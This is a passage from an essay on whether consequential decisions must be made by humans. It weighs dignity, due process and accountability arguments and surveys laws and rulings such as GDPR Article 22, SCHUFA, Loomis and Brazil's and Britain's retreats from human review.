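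This is the best part of the dignity case, but some of its force comes from the lives that mercy saves, and a machine might save lives too. Heyns allows that a robot with no fear for its own survival could hold its fire until someone shoots at it. The discretion that let Stigler spare a crew also lets other soldiers take revenge. If machines spared more people than soldiers do, the remaining objection would be that their targets had nobody to appeal to. Heyns thinks this would make the world bleaker. He may well be right, but it is hard to say how many lives the chance of an appeal is worth.

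Kahn argues that dignity counts against a complete ban. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only troops available would probably attack civilians, while the machines can tell civilians from fighters very reliably. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to send the machines. If capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities, he thinks dignity requires sending them, even when decent troops are available, as long as the machines are more careful than those troops.

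Kahn grants that killing people with robots may express contempt for them, as if they were rats in a derelict building. But he considers this a lesser wrong than the one done to civilians who die because an officer chose a less careful method. He admits asserting this ranking somewhat dogmatically, and most of the disagreement depends on it. Someone who shares Heyns's view can answer that few indignities are more serious than being exterminated like a rat.

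The object argument is weaker for the woman with multiple sclerosis than for a soldier. She is alive and can get her payment back. Officials who apply eligibility rules often have no power to waive them out of pity, so the model takes away less hope of mercy than a weapon does. The 400 extra people a year who received wrong decisions under the old system also have dignity. She can truthfully say that no mind ever considered her case, but whether that wrongs her depends on whether considering someone requires a mind or only attention to the relevant facts. The object argument rests on an undefended answer to that question.

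### The dignity of those who decide, and Catholic teaching

Some writers think the harm falls on the people who stop deciding. Saxon rejects much of Asaro's argument about the dead, but holds that people who hand complex moral decisions to machines stop using their own reason, and so give up part of their dignity. Autonomous warfare would be so fast that commanders would have little time to exercise or develop judgement.

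The Catholic Church has concerns of both kinds. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, bases dignity on the belief that God created humans in his own image. It holds that only humans are moral agents, so people remain responsible for decisions they use AI to make, and it repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) by his successor, Leo XIV, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It warns against a future that "reduces the other to a means" (quoted in Today's Catholic, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026), which is very close to Kant. Religion News Service reports that the pope also fears that leaving decisions to machines may weaken people's judgement (*In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve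 humanity*, 2026).

The encyclical holds that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, which gives the Catholic position an advantage over Kant's. If dignity rests on reason, it is unclear whether people with severe dementia have it, and a machine that reasoned well enough might acquire both dignity and a claim to judge others. Neither problem arises if dignity comes with being human. But the Catholic position depends on a belief about creation that many governments and voters do not share. The worry about weakened judgement is a good reason for people to keep making plenty of decisions, but it doesn't show that a human must decide each of 10,000 disability payments.

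### Tasioulas and Huq on human judges

Outside warfare, the debate is about whether people have a right to a human decision. European data protection law already gives them something like this right, and scholars have been looking for a way to justify it.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), the philosopher of law John Tasioulas starts from a passage in Plato about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens learns from them, explains the illness and gives no treatment without their consent. Tasioulas thinks a system that has learned from many past cases resembles the slaves' doctor because, even if its rulings are correct, it doesn't treat people as able to weigh reasons and act on them. In his view, law should respect that capacity, and does so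 partly by publishing rules that people can plan around and partly through judges who justify their rulings by those rules.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of experts as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas requires more than a persuasive opinion. Ordinary people must be able to follow the explanation, and it must justify the decision as well as describe how it came about, and give the real reason for it. He mentions a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. If a second program had written a good essay about the shape of wolves' ears, it would not have explained the model's answers. Current language models can write clear legal reasons, which meets part of this demand, but it is often hard to tell whether those reasons produced the answer.

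Tasioulas acknowledges that machines could correct some faults in human decision-making. One study of American asylum cases found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although applicants were assigned to judges at random.

The main sceptic is the American legal scholar Aziz Huq. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decider: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the state's duty to treat people individually and with reasons, and harm to society at large. Huq concludes that none supports a general right. The evidence he reviews suggests that machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks both can do. He also does not think machines are especially opaque, because a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court just as baffling as an algorithm.

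Huq also denies that a human decider is more respectful. A claimant who goes before an official must expose her weaknesses to a powerful stranger, who may be in a hurry or dislike her. The woman with multiple sclerosis might prefer not to describe her bladder trouble to anyone. Huq suspects that the remaining reason to want a human decider is a raw wish to talk to a human, which the next generation may not share.

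Tasioulas and Huq are partly talking about different institutions. Tasioulas writes about appellate judges, and anticipates the complaint that he compares machines with judges at their best. He replies that a human judge at least has the capacity to live up to the ideal, so people can reasonably hope for it. Huq has in mind bail hearings and benefit offices, where officials rank people quickly and move on. Huq's picture seems more realistic for an office with 10,000 payments to review.

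Tasioulas and Huq are also closer in their conclusions than their titles suggest. Tasioulas thinks that something of value is lost when a machine replaces a judge, but that gains in accuracy or cost may sometimes justify the loss, so he does not claim an absolute right to a human decision. Huq doubts that an accurate machine's decisions lack anything the law should protect.

Huq's case does depend on the error rates. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This matters for the disability office because someone had to settle the right answers before 2% of decisions could be counted as wrong. That is easy when the question is whether a claimant's savings are below a limit, but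 whether she is fit for work depends partly on a judgement about how much pain and exhaustion a job may reasonably involve. A model may match the examiners' judgements more closely than officials do, but those judgements may still be wrong.

Even so, several legal writers have abandoned the right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has failed on every rationale, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and calls for better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

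### Whether a hearing needs a hearer

Due process looks more promising, because it includes a right to be heard, and only a person seems able to hear someone. The argument is that people are entitled to a hearing before a serious decision goes against them, that hearing someone means understanding what they say and being willing to change one's mind, and that machines understand nothing. If all of this is true, a human must give the hearing.

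Whether a hearing requires a human decider depends largely on what the hearing is for. Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis writes to say that her records come from an unusually good month. A system that reads the letter, identifies why it matters and restores the payment has done what she needed, whether or not it has any inner understanding. That is enough if hearings exist to correct mistakes, but people also value a hearing they expect to lose. Tasioulas thinks they want someone to take their arguments seriously and to answer for the result. Huq is less persuaded, and notes that most criminal defendants take part in their trials through a lawyer.

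Huq discusses a case that seems to favour a human decider, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but warns against designing a system around it, because people who correct some of a machine's errors also add their own. When American federal judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew, and in some places nearly doubled. Studies of probation officers found that predictions of reoffending became less accurate when officers overrode risk scores.

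How far this warning applies depends on when the human steps in. In the disability office, suppose the model stops 1,000 payments a year and all 200 of its mistakes are among them. If an official then reviews all 10,000 cases afresh and makes the final decision in each, the office is back to 600 mistakes, as many as it would make without the model.

Suppose instead that an official looks only at stopped payments, and only when the claimant asks. Half of the 200 people with a good complaint ask for a review, and so do a tenth of the other 800, which makes 180 cases. An official who still errs 6% of the time restores 94 payments that the model wrongly stopped and about five that it rightly stopped. The office ends up with about 111 mistakes, fewer than the officials or the model would make alone. The weakness of review is that 100 of those mistakes affect people who had a good complaint but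 never asked. The calculation is rough, because disputed cases are probably harder than average, though claimants may also bring facts that the model never had. But it suggests that Huq's objection counts much more against the strictest version of the human-authority norm than against a right to review.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right does not require a human to have made the original decision.

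AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for disputed unemployment benefits, in which an AI tool reads the transcript of a hearing and drafts a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Lawyers have an old maxim that the one who decides must hear. A referee can hardly read a long transcript in five minutes, let alone weigh it, so the referee would sign the ruling, but the AI tool would do most of the hearing that the maxim requires of the decider.

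In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue from democratic equality, and their argument does not depend on whether machines can understand. They say that those who judge others in a democracy should also be open to judgement, so that the two sides could in principle change places. A machine can never be the defendant or the claimant, so they conclude that it should not judge, however accurate it is. Their model is the criminal jury, whose members know that they could one day be on trial.

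This argument has advantages for campaigners. It does not depend on machines making mistakes, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson chose it because they expect arguments about mistakes to lose force. It also does not depend on claims about consciousness that might become doubtful as machines improve. Even a juror with no sympathy for anyone qualifies under it, because the state can put that juror on trial too.

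Role reversal less clearly describes the officials people actually face. An asylum officer with a secure nationality is very unlikely ever to need asylum, though asylum decisions are among those the human-authority norm most obviously covers. A defender can say that the roles need only be reversible in principle, but the less likely a reversal is, the less it can encourage an official to be careful or humble. Role reversal fits the disability office better, since almost anyone can become disabled.

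A defender of the model can also reply that the voters and legislators who approve it can fall ill too, and will then be judged by the same rule as everyone else. They are open to judgement when they choose the system, even though the system is not. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument works only if it matters that the person deciding this particular case could be in the claimant's place. That is plausible for a jury deciding whether to convict, but less so for a decision to renew a payment.

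Tasioulas describes a similar idea, reciprocity, in which judges and citizens are guided by the same laws and recognise each other as able to reason about them. He bases it on a shared capacity to reason, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base theirs on being exposed to the same power. Their objection would therefore still apply if machines ever acquired this capacity to reason, which Tasioulas does not expect of current technology, but his would no longer apply.

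### The responsibility gap

The argument from accountability is about what happens after something goes wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
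2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So for some of the harm it does, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), and added that it is wrong to fight with a weapon whose killings nobody can answer for. He argues that we cannot fairly blame the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, or the commander, who could not control which target it chose, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Heyns makes a similar point in legal terms, arguing that the right to life includes a right to have someone held to account for an unlawful killing. A weapon that leaves nobody accountable would therefore violate this right even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

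But people often answer for things they could not foresee in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible for the bite without knowing in advance who will be bitten. The head of the disability office knows much more, because tests have shown that the model will get about 200 cases a year wrong. Whoever decided to use it anyway can fairly be asked why, how the office looks for the mistakes, and how quickly it corrects them. Ministerial responsibility already works this way, and deeming provisions go further.

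In that respect, accountability might even be a reason to use the model. A minister who kept the officials, knowing that the model made a third as many mistakes, would have to explain the 400 additional mistakes.

Tasioulas accepts that humans can answer for a system, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility from answering for a decision. If the claimant asks why the office stopped her payment, the minister might reply that the office chose a model that is right 98% of the time. Parliament might ask for that information, but it doesn't explain the decision in her case. An official who had decided the case could say that two clinic letters seemed to show a recovery, and the claimant could then explain why they did not. Tasioulas thinks it is valuable in itself for someone to answer for the particular decision, even if the person it affects believes it is wrong.

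That does not mean the official has to decide the case beforehand. When she complains, the official could open her file, work out why the payment stopped, and either defend the decision or reverse it. From then on, a human answers for her particular case. The official must be able to trace the model's workings and have the power to overrule it, but no human has to decide the other 9,999 cases.

A more practical worry is that responsibility may be shared among too many people. Heyns remarks that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. The supplier may blame the data, the office may blame the supplier, and the minister may blame the office. Officials can shift blame the same way without a computer, and the usual remedy is to name the responsible person in advance.

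Accountability therefore does require a human, and more clearly than dignity or due process does. Nobody can dismiss a machine or put it under pressure by questioning it in parliament. But the human need only answer for the decision, which is the least demanding of the three versions of the human-authority norm. Combined with Tasioulas's point about particular decisions, accountability also supports human review.

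### Acceptance, enforcement and reach

Governments have endorsed the norm despite philosophers' doubts. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, supporters of such a right include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, and governments responsible for most of the world's population have endorsed it. They support a right to have a human with the final say review important AI decisions. This right belongs to the looser version of the norm, which due process supports best.

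Shany (2023) finds that norm entrepreneurs have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has considerable political support, but its moral basis is still disputed. This dispute may not matter much at first, since the norm against poison gas outlasted similar doubts. But a government that could save money by using an accurate machine would have a strong motive to ask what the objection is, and an appeal to dignity could mean several things. Huq cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses.

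A court would also find it hard to establish whether somebody considered a claimant as an individual, but much easier to check whether the office told her its reasons and let her reply.

One drawback of attaching the human-authority norm to due process is that the norm's opponents can appeal to due process too. Huq proposes a court-enforced right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" as the better way to address due process concerns. A government could fully comply with that right without any human deciders.

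An official could not use any of these arguments to determine which decisions are consequential. Heyns's argument applies most clearly to weapons. He distinguishes them from self-driving cars, which may kill people but are designed to avoid it. The role-reversal argument best suits criminal trials. Tasioulas would judge each use of AI separately, according to the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available. That is sensible advice for a legislator, but an office that would rather not employ a human to make decisions would have plenty of room to avoid doing so.

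## Laws and court rulings: the reasons given for a human decider

France restricted decisions by computer in 1978, well before most philosophers took up the question, and the rest of the European Union adopted a similar rule in the 1990s. The people who wrote, applied and later loosened such rules gave their reasons in drafting papers, preambles, judgments and, in Brazil, a presidential veto. Those reasons show which older commitment, such as dignity or due process, they were relying on. Court orders are better evidence of this than preambles, because a legislator can praise dignity in a preamble without acting on it, while a judge has to choose a remedy. The judge will order an explanation if he or she thinks the complainant lacked one, or send the case to a person if he or she thinks a machine should not have decided it.

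Legislators often don't make clear what they want the human for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the jobs a human might do in an automated system, including catching errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected and taking responsibility. These call for different people with different powers, and a legislator who requires only "human involvement" could have any of these jobs in mind.

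### France's 1978 law and the 1995 directive

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry over the project, called SAFARI, led to the data protection law of January 1978. The law's first article requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. "Human identity" is close to dignity, but the article is general and gives nobody a particular right.

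Section 2 had more force. It barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automatic processing that described that person's profile or personality. Officials and companies could take such processing into account but could not rely on it alone. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind an automated result used against them. The law therefore paired a rule about human deciders with an independent due process right.

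Portugal and Spain adopted similar rules in the early 1990s, but few other countries did so before the EU passed its data protection directive in 1995. Lee Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000) examines the drafting papers for Article 15 of that directive. The European Commission's 1990 draft closely followed the French rule for officials and companies but left out the one for judges. The Commission's reason was essentially the right to be heard. It explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that a powerful institution takes away their chance to influence the outcome when it decides on the basis of their "data shadow", the picture of them in its files.

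In its commentary on the 1992 draft, the Commission also warned that a human decider may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and end up "abdicating his own responsibilities". This concern is about the accountability of the official making the decision more than that of the minister. A rule that any human signature could satisfy would do little to address it, and the Commission wrote that human judgement must have its place. Bygrave similarly reads "solely" to mean that a decision is fully automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result, even when the paperwork names a person as the decider.

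Neither of the Commission's explanations mentions dignity. Bygrave adds it as an interpretation, suggesting that a data shadow threatens a person's dignity when it displaces the real person. Bygrave and a colleague had earlier written that the interest in non-automated decisions is "ultimately a concern for human dignity". *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) compares how privacy law was made in Europe and the United States. It argues that European lawmakers created a right to a human in the loop to protect people's dignity, while American lawmakers encouraged full automation because they thought computers were fair and objective.

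The two histories are consistent if dignity explains why Europe had data protection law. In 1969 West Germany's Constitutional Court applied the object formula to files, and held that the state would violate dignity by cataloguing a citizen's whole personality. But the ruling concerned what the state may collect and did not address who should make decisions. To justify a rule about who decides, the Commission cited participation and responsibility.

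The Commission's examples support the same conclusion. It objected to an employer rejecting an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. It accepted that lenders could let a computer approve loans, but if the score was bad, it wanted someone to make a "flesh and blood" study of the case before the lender gave its final answer. If being judged by a machine were an insult in itself, the people whose loans the computer approved would have been insulted too. Due process has always concerned decisions that go against someone, so it explains the Commission's distinction better than dignity does.

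Article 15 was hard to use. Countries could ban the automated decisions it covered, as Belgium did, or merely give people a right to object, as Norway did. The article covered only decisions that evaluated aspects of someone's character, such as creditworthiness or conduct, and Bygrave thought it unclear whether a computer's refusal of a pension because of income and savings would count. Even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could leave them unchanged. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, later looked for case law on the article and found none, so the norm of human authority had regulators and courts behind it, but for years they did very little to enforce it.

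### Article 22 and the EU's court

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current privacy law, replaced the directive in 2018, and the rule became Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

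Someone whose online loan application fails can therefore ask the bank to have a person intervene. But stating a view and contesting a decision are part of the right to be heard, and the person is there mainly to hear the applicant. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. In the recital on Article 22, they added an explanation of the decision to the safeguards and listed error and discrimination among the dangers. They did not mention dignity there, though they did in the GDPR's article on employees' data.

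Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, thought Article 22 of the GDPR was worded more strongly than Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but doubted that it would change much in practice. Regulators tried to close one loophole in advance. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve decisions without real review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

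The EU Court of Justice gave its first major ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the agency would have owed her nothing and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

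After this ruling, an organisation can't easily avoid Article 22 by calling a computer's output a score. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even when nobody complains. This is the closest the EU court has come to the strictest version of the human-authority norm. The court justified the prohibition by the risks of automated profiling, including discrimination, and made no argument from dignity. It sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, and did not order a human to reassess the woman.

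In February 2025 the court explained what such a person can find out. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Showing her how far different data about her would have changed the result might suffice. If the company wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or judge, who would decide how much she could see.

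The court's reason was that people cannot state their view or contest a decision unless they know how the organisation reached it. Although the customer had lost only a cheap phone contract, the court went to considerable lengths to secure her a chance to contest the decision, but it didn't find that a human should have assessed her in the first place.

The EU court came near to explaining why a machine is not enough only in a less famous case, about airline passengers. The EU's rules on passenger records already required a person to check every automated match before the police acted on it. In 2022, the court held that these rules barred member states from screening passengers with self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control. It reasoned that with such a system it might be impossible to tell why the program had picked out a particular passenger, who would then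 lose the right to an effective remedy in court. So the court wanted humans in control for the sake of due process. By the same reasoning, a self-learning system whose matches could be reliably explained would be less objectionable.

### Due process in American courts

The US Constitution has no rule about machines, so American lawyers have had to rely on its guarantee that the government will not take anyone's "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law.

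The founding argument comes from *Technological Due Process* (2008) by the legal scholar Danielle Citron. American agencies normally have to consult the public when they make a rule, and give notice and a hearing when they decide a case. Citron showed that agencies were bypassing both requirements by using computer systems. In Colorado, programmers translating benefit rules into code got more than 900 of them wrong, in effect making new law that nobody had debated. The system made hundreds of thousands of faulty decisions, and claimants had little chance of finding out why.

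Citron's remedies are mostly procedural. Citron argued that agencies should test their code and open it to the public, and that their systems should keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision. An official who hears an appeal should explain in detail any reliance on the computer's answer. Citron also wanted humans to keep decisions that depend on flexible standards rather than fixed rules, because programs handled standards badly. A typical example would be whether a worker had "good cause" to leave a job. This last argument is weaker now, since language models handle vague wording far better than the software of 2008 did, but the case for an audit trail is as strong as it was then.

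The Supreme Court's precedents give mixed support for requiring a human decider. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the justices held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The hearing had to be in person and before an impartial decision maker, partly because many recipients could not put their case well in writing. The justices plainly assumed the decision maker would be human, but they had no reason to consider an alternative.

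Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments first and give him a hearing afterwards. It weighed the man's interest against the government's, and asked how likely a mistake was and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk. American judges still use this test. If a model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, the test gives a judge a reason to prefer the model, so this form of due process is then a weak basis for requiring a human decider.

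In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings the manufacturer kept secret, and that he was being judged by other people's records.

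The court rejected the appeal. It found that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate his score, and it did not require the company to reveal how it weighed them. It was more sympathetic to his other complaint. A defendant has a right to an individualised sentence, and the court thought there might be a due process problem if a score based on group data determined the sentence. It therefore ruled that COMPAS must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges about the program's limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had other reasons for it.

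*Loomis* requires a human decider on grounds of due process. However, the court was applying an older rule about sentencing, and the case already had an experienced human decider. Huq sees American law, especially criminal law, moving towards a right to a human decision, and *Loomis* fits that description well.

The Houston teachers' case of 2017 concerned a secret formula, owned by the software company SAS, that the city's school district used to rate teachers by estimating how much each had improved pupils' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whom the formula rated ineffective. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores, and the district accepted what SAS sent. Because each teacher's score depended on the scores of others, correcting a single error could change many ratings, and the district declined to have the analysis run again.

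A federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial because they had no meaningful way to challenge a score that could cost them their jobs. He threw out their separate argument that using the formula at all was irrational, observing that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He did not suggest that a head teacher should make the decision instead. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, a condition that a verifiable formula would have met.

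A federal judge in Idaho reached much the same conclusion in 2016. The state had used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and the judge found it so unreliable that it breached due process. The state could keep using a formula, but he told it to fix the formula, test it regularly, explain its decisions properly and make sure that people had help with appeals.

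Advocates who ask only for a human decider might get one and lose the explanation. Loomis had a human decider but got very little explanation, and the judge's presence made the program's secrecy easier to accept. An organisation that doesn't want to disclose how its system works could use a human decider in the same way. The Houston teachers won their argument about explanation, and whether a human decided mattered little to the judges in that case.

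### The Council of Europe's convention and the EU AI Act

Newer laws cover AI in general, so lawmakers could draw on human dignity, due process and accountability. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. One article protects human dignity and individual autonomy. Another requires accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A third covers procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. Governments must also ensure that these people get enough information to contest the decision.

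The drafters published an explanatory report alongside the treaty. In the section on dignity, they warned against reducing people to mere data points, which is the object formula again. They suggested human review, before or after a decision, in the section on procedural safeguards. This placement is small but telling evidence of their reasons for suggesting human review, because they could have put it under dignity.

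The EU, Britain and the United States all signed the convention on the first day, in September 2024, although Jones had found the United States unreceptive to a right to a human in the loop. The convention probably gained wide acceptance more easily because it lets each country choose its own measures and does not require any of them to keep a human decider. A government can therefore commit to human dignity under the convention without changing who handles its benefit claims.

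The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is more specific. It cites dignity mainly to explain outright bans, such as the one on "social scoring", in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems that remain legal, such as those that sort job applicants or assess benefit claims. The person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

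The stated purpose of human oversight in the EU AI Act is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is closer to the reason for putting a guard rail on a factory machine than to human dignity, due process or accountability. The act's strictest checking rule has a similar basis. It applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, and requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may relax this for police and border work. The legislators justified the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, and that reason will weaken as matches become more reliable.

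The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Like the convention's rule on information, this right is a due process protection.

Courts are the only area where the legislators wrote that the final decision must remain a human activity. They put this in a recital and linked it to the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. France, too, has had stricter rules for judges than for officials since 1978. In 2018 its parliament allowed fully automated administrative decisions but kept a ban on judgments that rest on automated assessments of someone's personality. The Constitutional Council accepted the change for officials on condition that the authority could explain to each person, in detail, how the program had reached its result. This ruled out systems that revise their own rules without supervision. Over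 four decades, the strictest version of the human-authority norm has held best for judges, who make a small share of the decisions it is supposed to cover.

### Retreats in Brazil, Britain and the EU

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to ask for review "by a natural person" of fully automated decisions that affected their interests. That December, President Michel Temer issued a decree removing the reference to a natural person. Congress restored human review the following year, while allowing the regulator to relax the requirement for small organisations, but the new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed the provision.

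In his message to Congress, Bolsonaro argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He said it would also interfere with credit risk assessment, which would reduce lending to consumers and affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand. Brazilians can still demand a review and ask about the criteria behind a decision, but companies may automate the review. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that would restore a right to human review for high-risk systems.

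In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, a government taskforce on deregulation recommended in 2021 that ministers scrap Article 22, which it considered burdensome and costly for organisations that wanted to automate routine work. The government consulted on this and dropped it because most respondents regarded human review as an important safeguard. Instead, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, except a new one for "recognised" interests such as preventing crime. The older restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still give people information about an automated decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Ministers presented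 the whole act as a measure for growth, worth an estimated £10 billion over ten years.

Neither government argued that automated decisions were exempt from dignity or fair procedure. That matters for the claim that successfully attaching a new norm to an old one forces opponents to explain why the old one should not apply. Bolsonaro and the British ministers talked about credit, costs and growth, and did not need to discuss the old norm at all. In Britain, human review survived because of the due process argument that people need some way to get a bad decision corrected, but the general restriction on automated decisions did not survive.

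The European Commission proposed a change of its own in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two main amendments to Article 22. The first would have replaced a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision on when organisations may make them. The second would have let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Under the present wording, regulators can object that automation was unnecessary because a person could have decided just as well, and the second amendment would have removed that objection.

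EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the Commission was turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The EU's data protection authorities also defended the prohibition in principle. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also wary. They dropped the new structure of Article 22 in an early compromise text, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed.

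Part of the Commission's idea came back in May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise, kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions, along with human intervention, the chance to state a view and the right to contest. But the negotiators accepted in a recital that an organisation may automate a decision it needs for a contract even though a human could also take it, citing greater legal certainty. A recital has less force than an article, but judges use recitals to interpret the law, so the change could make the contract exception easier to use. As in Britain, the negotiators were more willing to compromise on who makes the decision than on what people can do about it afterwards.

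The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Irish minister Thomas Byrne promised that the package would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament has more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy to deal with, by the count of the campaign group noyb (*Ranking*), and expects to reach its position in February 2027. The two sides can begin to negotiate only then, and until they agree, Article 22 remains in force as written in 2016.

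## Government practice: ministers and officials who must answer for machines

Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects. Constitutional rules on accountability determine which minister or official must answer for that decision, and they apply even if the person never complains. Governments were already using computers to make millions of decisions before many people asked whether those rules still worked.

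### Officials who decide in a minister's name

Acts of Parliament usually give powers to a minister, who could not use them all in person. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a factory, and the owners complained that the minister had never considered the matter. The court rejected the complaint. Lord Greene held that ministers normally act through "responsible officials of the department" (quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*). He added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer to Parliament for that choice.

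In law the official's decision is the minister's own, not a delegated one, as FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a seminar by a group of barristers, explains. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, notes that the usual limits on delegation therefore do not apply, including the rule that whoever delegates a power must keep close control over its use. That is tolerable when the official is a civil servant, who can query an instruction, refuse an unlawful one and explain the decision to the minister afterwards. Extending the same freedom to a program would be riskier, because nobody can discipline a program and its results may be hard to explain.

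British judges have not yet settled whether the doctrine covers software. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Philip Sales warns them not to assume that it does. When a law names the person who must decide, improper delegation lets that person "shuffle off responsibility". Most legislators also never thought about automated systems when they named that person. Sales therefore thinks a department must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine. He sees much less difficulty if a human takes an active part in each decision.

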